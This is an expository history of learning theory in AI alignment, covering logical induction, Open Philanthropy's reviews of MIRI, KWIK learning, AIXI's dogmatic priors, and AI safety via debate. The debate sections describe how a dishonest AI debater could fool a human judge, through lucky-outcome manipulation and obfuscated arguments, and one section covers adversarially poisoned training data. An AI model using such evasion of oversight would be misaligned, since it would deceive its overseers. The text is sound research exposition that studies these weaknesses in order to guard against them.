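*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps refining those probabilities. The idea comes from a stock market. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explained that each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents is a probability of 50 per cent. Every day the reasoner posts its prices and must buy or sell at them, while a separate process keeps proving theorems.

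A trader is a program that chooses its trades for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, many combinations of true and false for the remaining statements are consistent with the theorems proved so far, and the trader's holdings have a value under each combination. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The market's prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

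Suppose the reasoner always priced a share at 30 cents if it paid $1 when a particular distant digit of π was a 7. A trader could sell one share, wait for somebody to compute the digit, and then sell a share in the next. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would earn an average of 20 cents per share, and its winnings would grow forever at limited risk. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake, so its prices for such shares must approach 10 cents if no efficient trader can find a better pattern in the digits.

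*Logical Induction* derives many other properties from the same criterion. The reasoner learns to recognise patterns among true statements, often long before it could check the statements one by one. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) summed up this property by saying that the algorithm "outpaces deduction". The reasoner also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

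The criterion resembles a regret guarantee, with traders in place of experts. A trader profits from errors in the prices, so limiting its profit limits how much better than the reasoner it can predict. The algorithm also follows a familiar plan, in which it gives every trader on an infinite list a limited budget, with smaller shares for those further down, and then looks for prices at which their combined orders can earn almost nothing.

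The weighted majority algorithm has a definite limit on its mistakes, but logical induction guarantees nothing by any particular date. You could replace a logical inductor's first billion days of prices with nonsense and it would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can win only a finite amount in a finite number of days. Anyone relying on the prices on a given day therefore needs a further argument that the algorithm has already learnt enough. MIRI called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)".

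### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, and MIRI submitted five. Two were the papers on logical uncertainty. Another, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about a proof-checking system that reasons about itself. *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, who later started a programme of learning theory for alignment. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

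The reviewers included four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. MIRI asked for logical induction, the work it was proudest of, to remain confidential, so the external reviewers did not see it, and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add.

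Before the reviews began, Soares forecast how the external reviewers would respond.

| Work | Soares's forecast (bad / "meh" / good) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Its one external reviewer was impressed |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
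| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both external reviewers saw little value in it |
| Logical induction | No forecast | No external review |

The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the paper on proof checking. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done considerably more. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

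### What the specialists said

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains three reports on the online-learning paper. The first external reviewer listed nine relevant papers and theses on delayed feedback and thought MIRI should have used the existing framework. The reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem and could not confirm that it was correct, but thought it could probably be repaired. The reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two.

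One of the works MIRI had missed was by Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), who proved that standard algorithms have regret of order √D when an adversary delays the answers, where D is the sum of all the delays. If every answer takes one round to arrive, D equals the number of rounds T, and the bound is the usual √T. The bound holds however long the individual delays are, so the reviewer was right that earlier theory already covered some unbounded delays. But the theorems MIRI had overlooked do not cover its hardest examples, the batches described above. In those batches, the delays add up so quickly that the regret permitted by √D grows in proportion to the number of cases. After 10,000 cases, the delays total about 41 million, and the square root of that is about 6,400.

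The second external reviewer was harsher, saying that "any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity" could derive the main results in a day or two, because the algorithm was simple and the paper did not address efficiency. This reviewer thought the setting was new and so did not expect the paper to build on earlier work, which contradicts the first reviewer's reading list. The second reviewer also questioned MIRI's reason for abandoning ordinary regret. In a random environment, one can compare the learner with the expert whose expected loss is lowest, instead of the one whose actual loss turned out lowest. By that measure, "always ½" has no regret in the batch example. The impossibility result therefore depends on comparing the learner with experts who were lucky, although exponential weighting fails by either measure.

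The first reviewer thought it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to use infinitely many experts and unlimited computing power in a theory about reasoners with limited computing power. This is a fair objection to any claim of practical use, but it has less force against MIRI's narrower aim of finding out whether a coherent standard for limited reasoners exists.

The most important criticism came from one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Long delays create a distribution shift, because the learner sees the answers to short computations first and has to make predictions about long ones. By assuming a Bayes-optimal expert, MIRI assumed that a predictor that works on the short computations also works on the long ones. Theorists already knew that a learner with a correct model is immune to this kind of shift. The adviser would rather have assumed that the model was wrong in some way and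 looked for systems that could cope with the error. In this case MIRI's mathematics still depended on a particularly strong assumption linking the cases a learner has seen to those it has not.

The remark about the two cultures that was later quoted most came from a reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" but said "they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had looked at only a few of their papers, not very carefully, and added that the comment deserved "a huge grain of salt". The reviewer also compared the paper with Gold's work from the 1960s on learners that eventually identify a language, and noted that Valiant's PAC model had largely superseded that approach. *Inductive Coherence* guaranteed that its probabilities would converge, but the reviewer suspected that no algorithm could tell a user how close they were to their final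 values, which someone trained after Valiant would consider the most important thing for a user to know. The paper's own algorithm took doubly exponential time.

### Soares's replies

Soares called the second review of the online-learning paper "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He admitted that MIRI's notation was more unusual than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield", and that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The first reviewer had asked why MIRI hadn't simply used exponential weighting, but Soares replied that the paper included an example on which it fails.

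The deeper disagreement was about what counts as progress. A theorist who starts from PAC learning sees a doubly exponential running time as a failure. Soares, who was not looking for a practical algorithm, started from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every possible computer program and that no computer can carry out exactly. He wrote that, compared with Solomonoff induction, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", and that this was an advance.

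Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy against looking for technical difficulty. He expected a technique usable in a safe AI to have a core that could be explained in three paragraphs and would seem obvious to a reviewer. He thought most of the research's benefit at the time came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. The argument has some merit, since the proof for the weighted majority algorithm is also very short. But it makes the research hard to assess, because obvious results can also be unimportant.

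Soares's forecasts have the same weakness as evidence. He correctly predicted that reviewers would be unenthusiastic about the online-learning paper and would complain that it ignored standard simplifications. His other forecasts were less accurate. He gave the proof-checking paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good external review, and said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the online-learning result incorrect. Open Philanthropy observed that MIRI had expected a lukewarm response whether or not it had made substantial progress. Predicting that response shows that Soares understood the reviewers, but not that they were missing something. He also thought that "Scott Aaronson or someone of similar caliber" would be at least a little excited by the two papers together.

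### The grants

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the reviews, it recommended a single grant of $500,000, when MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million. The grant was partly a hedge, because the assessment was uncertain and few other groups were working on the problem. It also partly rewarded MIRI for helping draw attention to alignment early on. MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement.

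In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, and it concluded only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The positive review did much to change the funding, but its reasoning was never published, so outsiders could not weigh it against the critical reviews.

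Earlier in 2017, Dewey had estimated about a 10 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory of reasoning would significantly help people build aligned AI, or 20 per cent if there were little other alignment research. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He thought training systems on human examples and feedback was more promising. Soares replied that basic theory, such as Bayesian probability, can help engineers choose the right tools even if no machine follows it exactly.

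Dewey also considered whether AI researchers ignored the work for social reasons. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, and he believed such barriers had kept most philosophers from recognising its good work on decision theory. He doubted that they explained the reception of its AI research. The reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and his advisers had discussed the work at length before reaching similar conclusions. This is good evidence against simple misunderstanding, at least for the papers under review. It applies less to logical induction, which impressed the one outside expert known to have reviewed it for Open Philanthropy. Outsiders had fewer chances to judge MIRI's work after 2018, when it began keeping most of its new research private.

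### Learning when to ask

Open Philanthropy was hopeful in 2016 partly because some of MIRI's staff had started on a second agenda, closer to machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described eight problems. The first, "inductive ambiguity identification", is the problem the clean-up program had in its second office. A learner should detect when its training data leave a new case undecided, and ask a person.

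The agenda illustrates this with a well-known parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but researchers then found that it had learnt to measure brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. A better learner would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and requested a label.

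Here MIRI turned directly to learning theory. In active learning, the learner keeps every hypothesis that still looks plausible and asks for labels that will eliminate some of them. But most theorems about active learning assume either a very simple hypothesis class or test cases drawn independently from a source the learner could already sample in training. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one, say, 95 per cent of the time. A single error might be disastrous, so the agenda set a stricter goal, a guarantee that after a certain period the system would make no significant mistakes at all.

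The closest existing match was "Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer. This specifies precisely when to use the "query programmer" action that Steinhardt had sketched. KWIK also doesn't require independent samples, and the theory limits how many answers the learner may request.

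That limit can be enormous. The clean-up program makes at most 100 mistakes if it follows the majority of its rules. But suppose it must make none, and the true rule mentions all 63 attributes, so that only one combination of them marks a file for deletion. Until the program has seen that combination, any new one might be it, so the program has to ask. In the worst case it asks about nearly 2^63 combinations (about nine quintillion). Efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules or linear rules with few variables.

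KWIK also depends on realizability. If the true rule is missing from the hypothesis class, all surviving hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give that answer without asking. István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a version in 2011 that tolerates some errors in the class, but even for linear rules the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of variables. Taylor and her co-authors wanted a learner that could tell when none of its hypotheses fitted the world. They asked what statistical guarantee it could have if its hypothesis class were as rich as a neural network, and left the question open.

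## 2015 to 2025: theorists in the laboratories and the debate proposal

Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI, had proved theorems about learning, as had Jan Leike, who later led alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic. All three went on to work on real machine-learning systems. The theory that laboratory researchers developed furthest in these years came from complexity theory, a neighbouring subject that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Complexity theory shaped the debate proposal, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner.

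### Three theorists

Christiano worked on online learning. The problem in his *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (2014) resembles seating 100 wedding guests at 10 tables. In each round the learner gets two guests' names, assigns each to a table, and scores points that depend on the two tables. A method like weighted majority could keep regret low by treating every complete seating plan as an expert, but it would have to store a weight for each of the 10^100 plans, which no computer can do. Christiano's algorithm keeps regret low without listing the plans. A follow-up, *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning* (2015), showed that an algorithm of this type is the best possible among efficient ones, up to constant factors, if some widely believed conjectures hold.

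Steinhardt studied learning from mostly false data in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), written with Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant (not the Valiant of PAC learning). If only a fifth of the data are genuine, an adversary can invent four other populations that look just as coherent, so no method can be sure of a single answer. The three theorists therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be nearly right. In a second version, a few verified examples help the learner find the right one. They gave efficient algorithms for a broad class of problems and proved that their results were optimal in some settings. The set-up resembles the position of developers who can check only a little of the data a model learns from. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with risks from advanced AI, helped fund Steinhardt's work. *A Data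 Prism* (2017) extended the second version to cases where the genuine share is very small.

Steinhardt and Christiano helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of problems that researchers could study in machine-learning systems, before Steinhardt's paper reached the Symposium on Theory of Computing in 2017. Christiano and Leike then worked together on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. This lets people train a simulated robot to do a backflip, for example, even if they couldn't steer it through one themselves, because they can recognise a good backflip. In 2022 Christiano and Leike helped write the OpenAI paper that used RLHF to make language models follow instructions.

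In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave one reason for turning to experiments. Their theorem was about ideal debaters and an ideal judge, but whether debate would work in practice depended on how real people judge and what real networks learn. Leike's and Steinhardt's motives are harder to establish from their papers. Leike had shown that the leading ideal of a rational agent gave no objective standard, which may have made learning from people look more promising, but this is a guess.

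Christiano remained interested in theory. In the undated *AI alignment topics*, he listed research he wanted to fund, for people outside the usual paradigms of machine learning. The list included worst-case guarantees in learning systems, simple formal models of alignment, and a method of induction that avoids the "pathological" hypotheses that trouble Solomonoff induction and logical induction. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which returned to proving theorems.

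### An ideal agent with a bad prior

Leike's theorem, which he presented at COLT in 2015, was about AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It gives a prior probability to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that several optimality theorems about AIXI meant much less than they seemed to.

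AIXI assigns higher prior probabilities to environments with shorter programs, so its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. This choice hardly matters for prediction, where a different language adds at most a constant number of mistakes because evidence keeps arriving whatever the learner believes. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it may never get evidence against a false belief about the actions it doesn't take.

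Leike and Hutter built a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI. It starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but never rewards it again after its first departure. This environment is mixed with AIXI's usual prior in the ratio 1 to ε. As long as the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99 per cent sure that disobeying would end all reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so disobeying can be worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if another action would earn the maximum.

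Steinhardt had worried in 2014 about programs that penalise an AI's next action. Leike and Hutter proved that a prior favouring such an environment can determine the agent's behaviour indefinitely. For example, it can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Two of the optimality claims are weak for related reasons. AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, provided the measure weights the environments by AIXI's own prior. Under a different prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but so is every other policy. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment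 that rewards the first forever and punishes the second forever once their choices differ.

The dogmatic prior is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that a sensible prior would behave this way. But "sensible" is hard to define. Requiring that the agent's programming language be easy to translate to and from an ordinary one would not rule out a dogmatic prior built around a simple policy. For ε = 0.01, the translator that lets the dogmatic language run ordinary programs needs only about seven bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, so it is also short if the policy is simple. Someone would also have to choose the ordinary language, and an earlier attempt to find a natural choice mathematically had failed.

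A Bayesian agent still approaches the best possible behaviour in a standard class of environments if it can always recover from its mistakes and looks far enough ahead. Tor Lattimore, who later chaired COLT, had designed an agent that explores more than AIXI and approaches optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment. But this standard compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent caught in a trap with little reward left to gain can meet it perfectly. Lattimore's agent must also explore even when it predicts that the actions will probably be very damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter ended by asking what a good standard of optimality would be. For alignment, their result means that "act like the ideal agent" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies the prior, and a badly chosen prior can make the ideal agent useless.

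### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, arrived at debate while studying amplification, an earlier scheme in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants. Debate is a game for two AI systems:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
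4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training pushes each system to win more often.

In the example by Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters ignore everything else about the two places and follow one line of argument until they reach a point the person can judge. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate.

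The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, since a good opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### Why two debaters can settle so much

The mathematical argument replaces the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one powerful AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, H can settle every question whose answer is easy to check. This is roughly the position of someone who rates a model's outputs. A second system adds the power to find flaws. With alternating statements x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, Alice can force a win on question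 q exactly when

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that H finally decides for her. By a standard theorem, every problem in the class PSPACE can be put in this form with a polynomial number of turns. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. If both players are perfect, a quick judge can therefore decide questions that could take longer than the age of the universe to work out directly.

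Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. When Bob challenges her, she must say how many are in each half of the range. She correctly says four for the numbers 0 to 7, which commits her to three for 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. Each time she splits a false total, at least one part must be false, and Bob picks it. After four splits she is defending a claim about one number, say that 9 is prime, which the judge can check without help. For primes below about a trillion, the game takes only 40 splits.

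Complexity theorists already knew that one powerful prover can convince a quick judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But that theorem applies only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, so it fails if the task includes consulting a black box, such as asking a person whether a contract clause is fair. The debate theorem still holds then, which is why researchers wanted a second debater. Irving and colleagues nevertheless called the argument only an analogy, because no practical system can play perfectly.

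### The digit experiment

The 2018 debate proposal's one experiment with AI systems used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six random non-black pixels, and 48.2 per cent when shown four. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

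The judge chose between only two digits in a debate but among ten when working alone, which could have inflated the gain. However, the honest player counted as the winner only if it beat all nine possible lies about an image. Its success depended heavily on the rule that the liar must name a digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

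The experiment showed that evidence selected by opposing players can help a weak judge more than random evidence does. It didn't test whether training produces honesty, because the players weren't trained. They chose their moves by searching through 10,000 possible continuations with full access to the judge. The experimenters also assigned one player to be honest, and neither player could lie about a pixel's colour.

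### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem assumed that both players had unlimited computing power. Alice can defend a true count of primes only if she can do the counting, and real AI systems can't always do the equivalent. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also counted how often the judge has to consult a person.

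In one protocol, Alice writes out every step of a long piece of work, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore doesn't grow with the length of the work. For a long contract, the judge would read a few sentences instead of the whole document.

People disagree with one another and with themselves, so a second protocol treats each judgement as random. This allows a form of cheating that the 2018 paper had left open, in which a dishonest debater chooses a lucky outcome at every step. Each outcome is plausible by itself, but the final result is very improbable. In the new protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and the two debaters then draw it together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome, so neither can control it alone. Bob can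 stop the process if he thinks a stated probability is wrong, and the judge then tests it on human raters. If Alice says that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a medical study, about three quarters of the raters should find one.

The theorem assumes that small changes in human judgement have small effects on the final answer. If no judgement's probability changes by more than p, the final answer's probability may change by at most K times p. Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate can make the verdict as reliable as desired. The number of human judgements grows with K², so for a task of a million steps, debate saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000. The constant multiplying K² is also large. With the published figures and K = 1, testing one disputed probability takes about 20 million samples. Better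 analysis could probably lower this number, and the version the team checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants.

The protocol also requires Alice to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough patience could check all of it. It therefore loses an advantage of the prime-counting game, in which the players can explore an enormous argument without writing it down.

### Obfuscated arguments

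That ability has a serious weakness. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but nobody knows a quick way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which, so he loses. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments on debate.

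*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob give each of Alice's subclaims a probability instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice is rewarded if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. If she has hidden one false claim among ten and can't find it herself, Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one she picks is probably true, in which case his figure is only ten points too low and she gains little.

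The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The theorem therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when Bob's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ times ε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose six of nine studies find that a drug works and Alice relies on the majority. Two of the six would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 3. If the conclusion needs all nine subclaims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 9. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, so the protocol gives up some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with machine-checked proofs.

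Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she raises. The main result is that if both assumptions nearly always hold, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which Bob plays his best reply to Alice's strategy, and Alice does as well as she can given that he will.

The proof uses a method taken directly from online learning to show that a good Bob exists. Bob starts with equal probabilities for every answer. Whenever a test based on Alice's own strategy can tell his probabilities from the truth by a margin of at least δ, they shift to defeat that test. A regret bound limits the number of corrections to about 9N/δ², where N is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question and a margin of 0.1, the limit is about 1,800. But every correction uses the true answers, which nobody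 has, so the procedure can't train a real Bob.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original team as co-authors on the July 2026 revision. The error matters for any safety argument that uses the theorem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, outlines such an argument from a mixture of theory and experiment. This is the closest debate has come to meeting the strictest test of influence, but it is still a sketch, and no developer has relied on it to declare a system safe.

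### New theory and the human judge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice evaluates a logical circuit of about a million gates and writes down the value of each, and Bob names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three more to check it, for a total of 23. More generally, for any question that efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the number of bits is a poor measure of human effort when the disputed step is hard to understand. The paper also gave complexity theorists a new problem, because slightly raising the proven minimum that the judge must read would improve the best known results about circuit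 size.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose doing without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion would survive changes to a small share of the human judgements, because the judge can then check a random sample. If changing one per cent of the judgements never alters the conclusion, the sample is on the order of 100. The assumption that small changes don't matter looks doubtful for their main example, a long legal contract. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out in 2023 that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost millions of dollars, and a random check of 100 passages out of 10,000 would miss a single bad one 99 per cent of the time. The 2023 and 2025 debate theorems similarly require that conclusions not be very sensitive to small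 errors.

Most experiments since 2018 have used language models as debaters and judges. They provide some evidence that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard tests, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reached the conclusion in its title. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) reported a less encouraging result. It fixed the evidence, facts and conclusion of each speech and varied only how the speaker connected them, so better evidence can't explain a change in the verdict. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and had suggested majority votes among several judges. Voting helps correct individual lapses but does little about a bias that most judges share. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover shared bias either, because it takes human judgement as the truth.

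### The missing learning theory

The debate theorems assume that the players have good strategies and don't show that training will find them. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) acknowledged that no known theory explained why self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, should converge to optimal play. It described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so the first to start lying again wins.

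For a debate five levels deep, over arguments like the one about the nine studies (ρ = 3), the 2025 theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95 per cent of the time only if training brings both players within 0.000014 of their best possible payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two assumptions about Alice's arguments may each fail on no more than about one question in 73,000. The proof also allows Bob to consult Alice's strategy more than 10^20 times. Real training might succeed with much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

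In principle, developers could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she is wrong too often. But the check is reliable only if Bob has learnt well, since Alice can otherwise earn a high payoff with false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong opponent. This rule is sensible, but they don't prove that it leads to an equilibrium.

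Even perfect training would leave the errors. The guarantee is an average over questions from a fixed source, and it doesn't restrict which questions Alice gets wrong. A system with 95 per cent accuracy could get 50,000 of a million questions wrong, including every question on which a mistake would be disastrous. The guarantee also lapses if the distribution of questions shifts. Developers can continue training as new questions arrive, but UK AISI notes that this gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. The institute asks whether online training could work on actions a system is considering, before it carries them out.

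A few learning theorists have started to work on training. In 2023 Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan studied learning algorithms for games inspired by debate. These games have exponentially many strategies, but the winner is easy to determine. Many of the questions that The Alignment Project, an international research fund, wants answered are about debate and other forms of scalable oversight, meaning methods for judging AI behaviour that people can't evaluate unaided. One of UK AISI's open questions is whether theorists can derive a learning rate (the size of each training step) that guarantees debate will converge to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

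## 2016 onward: deep networks defeat the standard generalisation bounds

Alignment researchers turned to deep learning around 2016. In November of that year, an experiment on image classifiers showed that standard learning theory could not explain why deep networks work on data they have never seen. Safety researchers who wanted to predict a network's behaviour therefore had little reason to use the theory. Theorists have since found informative bounds for some large models, but these bounds cover new data only if it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

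### A bound above 100 per cent

The theorem for the clean-up program counts the rules in the hypothesis class. A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so its class is infinite and theorists need another measure of size. The classical one is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size d of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in every way, but no four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

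√(d/n)

after n examples. For a deep network, d is usually at least about as large as the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 50,000 images, the bound is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit would hold even for a classifier that guessed. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, a term that *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) illustrates with an upper limit of more than 100 per cent on a classifier's error. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take 100 million images.

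The theorem remains true, but it is useful only when examples far outnumber parameters, and deep networks often have many more parameters than examples.

### Random labels

Theorists could still hope that training used only a small, simple part of what a network can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings.

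| Training labels | Regularisation | Correct on training images | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | No | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | No | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised all 50,000 random training labels, taking only a small constant factor longer than it took to learn the true ones. It did no better than guessing on the test images, because random labels leave nothing to learn. It could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

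The two unregularised runs used the same architecture, training method and images, so any bound that depends only on those things must have the same value for both. To hold for the random labels, the bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy. That makes it useless for the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points. VC dimension therefore can't explain the smaller gap. Neither can Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, or uniform stability, which measures how much one training example can affect the result, whatever the labels are.

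Regularisation, which discourages a learner from fitting noise, didn't explain the difference either. It added about three points in the table, and the network generalised well without it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n examples described by k numbers each. For the 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels they used, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

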